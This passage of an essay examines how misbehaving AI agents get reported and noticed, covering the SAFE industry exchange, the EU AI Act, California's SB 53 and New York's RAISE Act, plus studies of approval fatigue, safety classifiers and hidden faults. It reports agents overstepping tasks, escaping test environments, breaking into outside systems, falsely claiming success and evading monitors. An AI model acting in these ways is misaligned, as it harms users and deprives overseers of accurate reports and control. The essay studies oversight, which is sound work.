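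CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, and emphasises sending them to independent outside bodies. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a plan for an American federal database that would require reports of the most serious events, such as deaths, and leave reports of near misses voluntary. One of the article's smaller examples is an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check the price. In Australia, the consultant Tsipursky suggests starting a near-miss register with government agencies and high-impact systems, using a common reporting template.

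The most developed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is unrelated to the hospital project of a similar name. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened a draft for public comment on 4 August. The draft comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, SAFE would collect information about AI security incidents, share it with the organisations affected, look for common causes and publish recommendations. Members would have deadlines for sharing what they know, such as 72 hours to notify customers.

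SAFE is confidential, like ASRS, but Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that it has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing information, and a vice president at Nvidia told Axios there had been very little pushback. That habit may be enough when an outside attacker is to blame, but a company has less reason to volunteer that its own agent broke into a customer's system.

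SAFE also lacks an independent body to fill the role NASA plays in aviation reporting. Accascina points out that SAFE is built around the participating companies, while governments and standards bodies are only "non-controlling observers". He wants individual reports to stay confidential and their lessons to become public by default, with narrow exceptions. The company whose system failed could correct mistakes in an account, but it would not decide alone whether the account was safe to publish. This seems right, because a company can always find some security reason to withhold an embarrassing lesson, and other companies using the same model would then never learn it.

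A reader who commented on Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes from test environments. The objection is reasonable for companies but applies much less to their employees. ASRS relies mainly on individuals who report what they saw or did, whereas SAFE and Shrishak's proposal rely mainly on organisations. A legislature could protect a clerk, nurse or engineer who reports an agent without excusing the company that built or deployed it.

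### When the agent made the mistake

Pilots often report their own mistakes, while an employee who reports an agent is usually describing something the agent did. The employee may still need immunity, because they may have approved the action. A coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times a day, and by the fortieth request its user may agree to delete a folder without reading the name. Reporting the deletion would then also mean admitting carelessness.

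The log probably records who clicked "approve", so the employer could identify that person without a report. This makes a waiver of discipline worth having, for the same reason it is for pilots. An employer could promise not to discipline anyone for an inadvertent approval reported within ten days of its discovery. The ten days should start at discovery because a false summary may look correct for weeks.

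Deliberate rule-breaking is harder to deal with. Suppose a nurse uses an unapproved AI tool to summarise a patient's notes and notices that it has invented an allergy. Under the FAA's first condition she would get no protection, because she chose to use the tool. But the hospital doesn't know the tool is in use, so it may have no other way to learn about the error. It would do better to waive the penalty for a first breach if she reports it promptly and stops using the tool. Some staff might then take the rule less seriously, but punishing her would discourage others from reporting similar errors.

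The FAA's waiver also excludes accidents, and employers that copied this condition could treat identical behaviour differently. Suppose two employees carelessly approve the same command, one at a company with good backups and the other at a company with none. Only the first would qualify for the waiver. The exclusion makes more sense as a way of getting information than as a judgement of fault. The waiver is most useful for events that would otherwise stay hidden, whereas investigators will look into a crash whether or not anyone reports it, and people will notice a missing database too.

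Reports about agents are harder to anonymise than reports about aircraft. An account of an ambiguous radio message still makes sense without the pilot's name or the flight number. But a developer investigating why an agent split a bill needs the exact instructions and the log, which may name the employee, the employer and the hotel. A neutral body could obtain the log before deleting the session's identifier, much as NASA can question a reporter before returning the identification strip. The developer would still know which customer's account the log came from, so it would have to promise not to tell the employer who made the report.

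Such a body would also need experts without a stake in the result. NASA can hire retired pilots and controllers, but many of the people who understand agents best work for the companies that sell them.

Apolitical's *Learning before harm*, written for public servants, favours handling AI near misses through the risk registers and incident reviews that organisations already have. It suggests checking in each review whether the person who found the problem felt able to report it. Internal channels are closer to the people who can change an agent's permissions, but the employer that runs them can also discipline the reporter. ASRS offers a compromise, since it accepts copies of reports from organisations' own systems. An employer could likewise use reports about agents to fix its own deployment and send copies to a neutral body that can warn everyone else.

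## The case for a legal duty to report

Public posts, bounties and confidential reports are all voluntary. A company can stay out of an exchange such as SAFE, or join it and withhold an incident that would drive away a customer. OpenAI had not publicly disclosed its agents' posts on the German wiki when outside researchers described them. Supporters of a legal duty conclude that the law should require companies to report what they know, and should protect employees who speak up when a company does not.

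A duty could also help companies that want to be open. If reporting is voluntary, a company that admits its agent deletes records looks worse than a competitor that doesn't report the same problem. If every company has to report, admitting the problem puts a company at less of a disadvantage.

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws of this kind. An invented case helps show how much they cover. A hospital's booking office asks an AI agent to remove duplicate appointments. The agent also deletes 60 genuine ones, then reports that it removed only duplicates. A clerk finds out when a patient phones about a visit missing from the calendar, and restores all 60 from a backup before anyone misses an appointment.

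### What a European hospital would have to report

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Here the provider is the software firm that built the booking agent, perhaps using another company's model, and the deployer is the hospital.

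Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. If the hospital has reason to think that normal use of the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If it identifies a *serious incident*, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within that time, the hospital must file the provider's report itself.

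Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (one that affects people in several countries). The provider must also investigate, and must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authority. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. If one company made both the agent and the model inside it, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead.

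All these duties fall on organisations. A clerk, nurse or programmer can trigger them only by telling someone at the hospital. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight of the agent to competent people with enough authority, but it doesn't require a reporting form or hotline for everyone else. The deadlines in Article 73 start when the provider or deployer "becomes aware" of the incident, and the article doesn't specify whether a hospital becomes aware when its clerk does or only when a manager hears about it.

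The deleted appointments would probably not count as a serious incident anyway. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to the Commission's draft guidance, the Act does not require lesser incidents to be reported. Under that guidance, a loss of patient data is irreversible only if the data cannot be reliably restored, and the clerk restored everything. If the hospital were still unsure after two days whether the backup would work, the guidance would call for an initial report.

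So the better staff are at repairing damage, the less the authority learns about the agent. The false summary isn't reportable by itself either. But the guidance includes indirect harm, such as a wrong analysis that leads a doctor to miss a condition. If the clerk had believed the summary and a patient had become seriously ill after missing a visit, the event would have been reportable, even though the agent's behaviour would have been the same.

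A near miss can be reportable only under the duty to warn about a risk, which doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. A hospital that concluded the agent was likely to delete urgent appointments again would therefore have to report the risk and suspend the agent.

### When the European rules apply

Nearly everything above applies only to *high-risk* systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that these are regulated products, safety components of such products, or systems intended for one of eight listed areas of use. Most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The list includes emergency patient triage and eligibility decisions for public healthcare, but an agent that only reschedules appointments probably falls outside it.

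In July 2026 the European Union postponed Article 26, along with the rules that define high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the definition applies. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

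For a medical device that contains AI, the Article 73 duty covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Europe's medical device rules have their own reporting system for other harm, so a hospital may have to report a faulty scanner and a faulty booking agent through different channels.

The companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, regardless of how a hospital uses the model. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according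 to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Another law might apply if the cause was an attack, for example if hidden text in an email had made the agent delete the appointments. Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* rules have required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in digital products. The clerk could hardly know which law was relevant, so the hospital needs to accept the report first and work out which law applies afterwards.

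### Complaining, and protection for those who do

Since August 2026, Article 85 has allowed any person or organisation to complain directly to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, says complainants don't need to show damage or a special interest. The clerk, a nurse, the programmer who installed the agent and the patient who phoned could all complain. The AI Office can also act on complaints about systems under its supervision.

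A complaint under Article 85 has to be about an infringement, but an agent can delete 60 appointments without its provider or the hospital breaking any rule in the Act, especially while the rules for high-risk systems are on hold. Authorities must take complaints into account, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to an answer or an investigation.

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive protects those who learn of a breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them for reporting it. The clerk, nurse and programmer could qualify, but the patient could not, because the patient does not work at the hospital.

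The protection covers only reports of breaches of law, so it has the same gap as the right to complain. A clerk who reports that an agent lied about a calendar may not be describing a breach. She could reasonably worry that she would need a lawyer to determine whether she was protected, and most people won't consult one over some restored appointments. A simpler rule would protect any employee who reports in good faith that an AI system did something its users had not asked for, whether or not anyone broke the law.

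### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), developers have 15 days to report a safety incident. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

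SB 53 also requires the office to provide a way for any member of the public to report a *critical safety incident*. A clerk, nurse, programmer or patient can therefore report one without going through an employer. However, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must also accept reports from the public. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the reporting form must include the date, a short plain description, whether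 the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

A clerk could supply the date and describe what happened, but she is unlikely to know which model the booking agent used, let alone whether its behaviour met a legal definition written for catastrophes.

Neither state gives the clerk much new protection. California's SB 53 protects only those employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes hospital staff and many of the developers' own engineers. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Both states have general laws against retaliation that may help an employee who reports an illegal act, and New York's also covers reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety. A clerk who reported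 restored appointments would have a weak case under either state's law.

A report may also fail to stop the agent. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) observes that American state laws on AI impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give no one the power to halt a running system. The European Act is stronger on paper because it requires a hospital that finds a risk to suspend the system.

### The thresholds are very high

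The RAISE Act defines a *catastrophic risk* as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure 50 or more people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. California uses nearly the same figures. The deletion of a company's infrastructure, among the worst of the 698 incidents that users posted on X, falls far short of these thresholds.

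California's definition of a critical safety incident also covers some events short of a catastrophe, including the theft or loss of control of a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that lies to a clerk about a calendar falls far short of this. New York's definition is similar because the governor agreed to approve the Act only with changes that, according to Davis Polk, brought it closer to California's law.

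The next table shows which variations of the booking case a company would have to report. The European column assumes that the agent counts as high-risk and that the postponed rules are in force, and the Californian column assumes a frontier model.

| What happens | European serious incident? | Californian critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk restores every appointment | No | No |
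| The backup fails, but no patient comes to harm | Possibly, if the disruption is serious | No |
| A patient misses a visit and needs hospital treatment as a result | Yes | Only if this counts as loss of control of the model |
| The agent hides its actions from its developer's monitor, and nobody is hurt | Probably not | Only if this materially increases catastrophic risk |

High thresholds can reasonably be defended as a way to keep authorities from being overwhelmed. The Commission's draft guidance describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter, without which authorities would receive a flow of reports that need no action from them. The curl project shows how quickly reports can exhaust the people who read them, and a government office that received reports of every minor oddity in Europe, such as a strange calendar entry, would be in a worse position.

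But the argument is about what a government should read. A provider has good reason to want much more, because its engineers can fix an agent that confuses genuine appointments with duplicates. Article 26 already requires deployers to pass on relevant information from their monitoring. A law could require hospitals to send minor cases to the provider, and the provider to send the authority only periodic totals and anything serious. California and New York put no duty on the hospital, so the developer depends on somebody there to report problems voluntarily.

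### Computing power and open models

Matias, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, and Zhang published a memo in October 2026 in response to the RAISE Act. They welcome the Act as an important step, but in their summary, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), they argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for agents. They would judge an agent's risk by how autonomously it works, where it is deployed and which tools it can use.

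The booking office case supports Matias and Zhang's argument. An agent needs permission to edit the calendar to delete 60 appointments, and a cheap model with that permission can do as much damage as the most advanced one. Matias and Zhang also cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Neither the deletions nor the worm requires a model trained with 10^26 operations.

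The computing-power threshold is a defensible way to choose which companies must plan for catastrophes, because computing power is fairly easy to measure before a model's release and roughly indicates which models might help someone build a weapon. It also spares small companies the paperwork. But it is a poor way to choose whose agents' everyday failures deserve attention. Europe's test has a different weakness because it looks mainly at intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is doubtful for an agent that can plan and adapt. For example, a hospital might buy a general office agent to manage a calendar and soon use it to decide which patients can wait.

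*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, raise a further problem. If the hospital's agent uses one on the hospital's own computers, the model's developer has no log of what happened and may not know the hospital is using the model. New York's lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. Under Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer's report on a model modified by an unrelated party may describe the developer's limitations. This excuses an incomplete report but doesn't require anyone else to complete it.

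Matias and Zhang propose that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies involved in a deployment. This seems clearly right for open models, because the hospital or its software supplier may hold the only records. The European Act comes closer to this proposal than the American ones, since a hospital that built its own agent on an open model would probably be both provider and deployer. But any duty to report serious incidents would apply only if the booking agent counted as high-risk.

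### Reasons not to look

All three laws set the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident. Under Hochul's memo, the 72 hours start when a developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. A developer that never investigates a strange log may never make that determination. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching its old records, and a company more worried about regulators could have decided not to search.

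The hospital has its own reason to avoid investigating. If it concludes that the agent poses a risk, Article 26 requires it to stop using the agent, which may mean clerks have to go back to booking by hand. Blaming a calendar glitch is much more convenient. The requirement is sensible for a dangerous system, but it discourages early, uncertain warnings. Hospitals would probably report sooner if they could first restrict the agent, for example by removing its permission to delete.

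Fines need to outweigh these incentives. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state can sue. If a company thinks the attorney general has a 10% chance of discovering an incident it hid, the expected first fine is at most $100,000. A frontier developer could easily lose more than that from one customer who read the report. The scandal if the concealment came out may well deter the company more than the fine.

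One remedy is to require deployers to look for misbehaviour as well as report it. Article 26 requires them to monitor high-risk systems and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. This is a useful start, but the minimum is short. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, so a company that deleted its logs after six would have had no logs of it left to check.

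Matias and Zhang also think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reports easier to file, and strong rules for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. Such rules matter because the company that investigates an incident often sells the agent that caused it. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for results, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. Two companies could also investigate the same failure and file reports that can't be compared, because there are no agreed standards for incident reports or the analysis that follows.

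### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports together

Dixon and Frase's CSET proposal would keep the legal duty for organisations but add voluntary and public reports. In the booking office, the mandatory channel would probably produce no report, since nobody was hurt. The clerk could use the voluntary channel to describe how she found and repaired the damage. The patient could use the public channel to report only that an appointment had disappeared and come back, which is weak evidence by itself. But if patients of five hospitals with the same agent reported the same thing, an analyst would have good reason to ask the provider about it.

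The best argument for combining a legal duty with voluntary reports is that the reports make the duty easier to enforce. If an outside body receives the clerk's report but none from the provider, it knows which provider to question. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 60% would raise the expected cost of hiding an incident from $100,000 to $600,000 with the same fine. A company that expects its customers' staff to report an incident also gains less by keeping quiet, and would rather the authority heard its own account first.

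The channels could also undermine each other. A clerk who approved the deletion may not report it if her account goes straight to an office that can punish her or the hospital. The body that collects reports would therefore need to be separate from the one that enforces the rules, as in American aviation. The collecting body could tell the enforcer that a particular agent had deleted appointments at several hospitals without revealing who had reported it. If only one hospital were involved, the description might identify the clerk, so the body would sometimes have to wait for a report from another hospital before passing on the first.

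## Can people tell that an agent is misbehaving?

Rewards, immunity and legal duties can give people a reason to report an agent's misbehaviour, but only if someone has noticed it. Those who would rely on users and staff expect them to notice much of the misbehaviour, while those who prefer automated monitoring expect them to miss most of it. How much people notice depends largely on where the effects appear, as the example of the hospital's booking agent shows.

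| What the agent does | Example | How the clerk might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Causes damage that is visible at once | It empties today's calendar | The screen is blank |
| Causes damage that comes to light later | It deletes 60 appointments over the next two months | A patient phones about a missing visit |
| Falsely reports success | It says it texted every patient about a change, but the messages failed | She checks the list of sent messages |
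| Acts on a system she never looks at | It uploads the patient list to an outside website to find duplicates | She probably doesn't |

A false report can also hide other damage. While the clerk believed the agent had removed only duplicates, she had no reason to look for missing appointments.

Agents sometimes act where their users don't look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Without the check, the user might have received a working link and not questioned it. The owners of a system that an agent acts on may not notice either, as Anthropic learned from organisations its models had broken into during tests.

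### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of how people work with automated systems. *Automation complacency* means watching a system less closely than it needs. It occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. *Automation bias* means giving too much weight to a system's advice. An accounts clerk might leave a false claim unopened because the agent didn't flag it, or pay a split bill because the agent's summary listed it as valid. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't cure complacency.

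Agents create nearly ideal conditions for complacency because people use them to free up time for other things. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, eight of 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work.

Checking less can be reasonable. If an agent gets one result in 1,000 wrong and each check takes two minutes, a person will spend about 33 hours checking for every error found. That may be worthwhile for patients' allergies but not for taxi receipts. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) often chose deliberately to check less, and checked important work more closely. But some realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One noticed when an AI cited an article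 that didn't exist.

### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9%. Users push back more on other questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so neither figure measures how much misbehaviour they catch.

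Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that these habits change with experience. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

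That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone has caught misbehaviour. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help. Claude assigned these reasons, and Anthropic's staff couldn't read the conversations to check them. People who stayed for 750 sessions and people who gave up may also have differed from the start.

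Users can only interrupt sessions they are watching, and agents are working alone for longer. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested what people catch in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and nothing harmful ran if they approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the research on complacency.

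Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point over the classifier alone.

The results can also be used to check capture-recapture, which estimates how many items two searches both missed from the overlap in what they caught. The testers caught 143 dangerous commands and the classifier caught 937, with 137 caught by both, so the formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands in total. That would mean about 35 escaped both, but 110 actually did. The estimate was too low because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

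The figure of 13.6% may well be too low for people at work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and may have assumed that nothing in a study could do any damage. They also lacked a real user's main advantage of knowing what they wanted the agent to do. In a test by Anthropic, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" of a software project knows whether they meant to include the shared copies on the server.

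Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, to match the classifier, real users would need to be more than six times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command. The classifier has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since 14 August. Users in these sessions see fewer requests to approve an agent's actions, so they depend more on noticing problems in the results.

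### Errors in finished work

In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. They set up the agent's first attempt to be correct in two tasks, fail a visible check in two, and pass the check but contain a hidden fault in the other two. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

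Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second.

Most of those who missed a fault had tried to check the work. In 65 of the 71 attempts, people went beyond the required check, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Neither would necessarily reveal the billing fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 attempts, people produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

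Participants usually did not realise they had missed anything. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds elsewhere, a hospital should choose someone to check an agent's medication list for their knowledge of the drugs rather than their experience with the agent.

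Seeing an agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so they are weak evidence at best that the effect fades.

An agent's record of its own work can mislead people too. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research used the browser agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it. In a later experiment, 12 other people judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used either the standard display or a new one that listed the task's requirements and marked whether the agent had met each one.

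The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were more confident about these mistakes with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than with the standard one, at 3.6. The researchers had based the marks on the agent's own account, so a false claim could get a green tick. Showing an agent's claims about its work more clearly does little to help people when those claims are false.

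Questioning the agent may not help much either. In the game described in *RogueAI* (2026), players tried to identify which AI agent was deceiving them. They succeeded in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), when guessing would have given 50%, and asking more questions didn't clearly improve their chances. The players knew that an agent was lying, so an unsuspecting user would presumably do worse. But they had only the conversation to go on, whereas an employee can often open the relevant file and check.

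Developers catch false reports when they can easily test the result. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In about 23% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked, and the developer tried it and replied that it didn't.

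The study can't show how many false reports developers believed, because it includes only problems they raised in the conversation. This also affects its finding that 91% of the visible fixes followed a complaint and only 3% came from the agent correcting itself, since any error an agent corrected before anyone objected would be missing from the data.

### When users noticed what tests missed

In August and September 2025, many people correctly complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic traced the decline to three technical faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses too often.

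One fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic at first took the complaints for normal variation. It later admitted, in an account that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. Privacy controls also made the complaints harder to investigate. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

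Much the same happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, to shorten delays. It reversed this on 7 April because users preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a session left idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
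- On 16 April it told Claude to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because people sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples online.

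These were faults in the service, not misaligned conduct by a model, but they are still good evidence that users can notice problems that a developer's tests miss. The tests missed them partly because of which tests were chosen. When Anthropic ran a broader set, one test showed a 3% drop caused by the instruction to write less.

The cases also suggest that heavy users can detect a general decline in an agent's work, even if no single answer proves it. Suppose an agent normally fails at 10% of tasks and a fault doubles the rate. Someone who gives it only five tasks can't tell the difference, but someone who gives it 100 will see about 20 failures instead of 10, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 16. Heavy use won't help users catch an agent that lies once in work that otherwise looks excellent.

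### Right about the fault, wrong about the cause

Willison (2025) noted that some users had accused Anthropic of deliberately making Claude worse to save money. In 2026, some users felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic replied both times that the causes were technical. The users had correctly noticed that something was wrong, but most could not find out why.

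People also mistake agents' errors for deliberate misbehaviour. When Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database, it may have been wrong rather than lying. Anthropic distinguishes *overeager* behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, from honest mistakes, such as deleting a shared file that the agent took for its own. A user who loses a file may well call either kind of behaviour sabotage.

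More information doesn't always make the cause clear. Tang and colleagues used an AI model to classify the causes of the episodes they found. Even with evidence from the conversation, it couldn't determine a cause for 48% of the false reports. Software can also flag problems that don't exist. A second check removed nearly half of the episodes the model had first extracted, in some cases because the developer had never been dissatisfied.

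False alarms about whether an answer is wrong may be less common. In the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the averages imply that people rejected only two of 48 correct answers and accepted 22 of 48 wrong ones. Both figures come from 12 people, but if they are typical, developers should take users' reports of wrong results seriously and treat users' theories about the agent's motives as guesses.

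A confession from the agent does little to support such a theory. It is useful evidence of deceit only if an agent that lied is much more likely to confess than one that made an honest mistake. Suppose that one false report in ten is a lie, and that when users accuse an agent of lying, it confesses 90% of the time if it did lie and 80% if it didn't. A confession then raises the chance that it lied from 10% to only about 11%. These rates are invented, but a user can get a rough idea of the real ones by accusing an agent of something it plainly didn't do and seeing whether it apologises.

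An agent's explanations can also sway software, so Anthropic doesn't give them to its classifier. The classifier did worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic gave it the agent's messages and tool results.

### Planting faults in real work

None of these experiments measured how often people notice an agent misbehaving in their own everyday work, when they have something to lose. Dissanayake and colleagues call for studies of natural failures in larger projects. These would be more realistic, but nobody can count the natural failures that everyone missed. Planting faults would avoid this problem when testing staff, as it does when testing monitors.

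A hospital might ask its booking staff to agree to the agent making deliberate mistakes during the next six months, without being told when or what kind. To keep real patients safe, the agent could delete the appointments of fictitious patients, or falsely claim to have messaged them. A supervisor would reveal each mistake after a fixed time and ask whether the clerk had noticed it, since some people notice a problem and say nothing. The hospital should also count how often staff suspect the agent when it has done nothing wrong.

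The planted faults would have to be rare, because staff who came across one every day would soon start looking for them. Participants in the Python study nearly doubled their success rate after they saw their first results. Planting only one fault per person would avoid this problem but require many people. If the true detection rate is about 14%, a study of 100 people would measure it to within about seven percentage points, and a study of 1,000 to within about two.

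The hospital would need separate results for each row of the table at the start of this section, because an overall average would depend mostly on which faults it chose to plant. Suppose staff noticed 80% of the deleted appointments within a week but only 10% of the false claims about messages. The hospital could then rely on its clerks to find missing appointments and use software to check the agent's claims against the list of messages sent. If staff also noticed most of the false claims, the case for relying on them would be much stronger than the experiments so far suggest.

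## Do people who notice report it?

The clerk who found 60 appointments missing from the hospital's calendar could restore them without telling anyone. Then the people able to change the booking agent would not know it had misbehaved. The case for relying on users and staff assumes that enough people in her position report what they find. Supporters of bounties, immunity and legal duties doubt this, though they disagree about what would persuade her to report.

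Researchers have measured for decades how often hospital staff report harmful events. They count the events independently, usually by reading patients' records, and then check how many of them staff had reported.

### The share of harm that staff report

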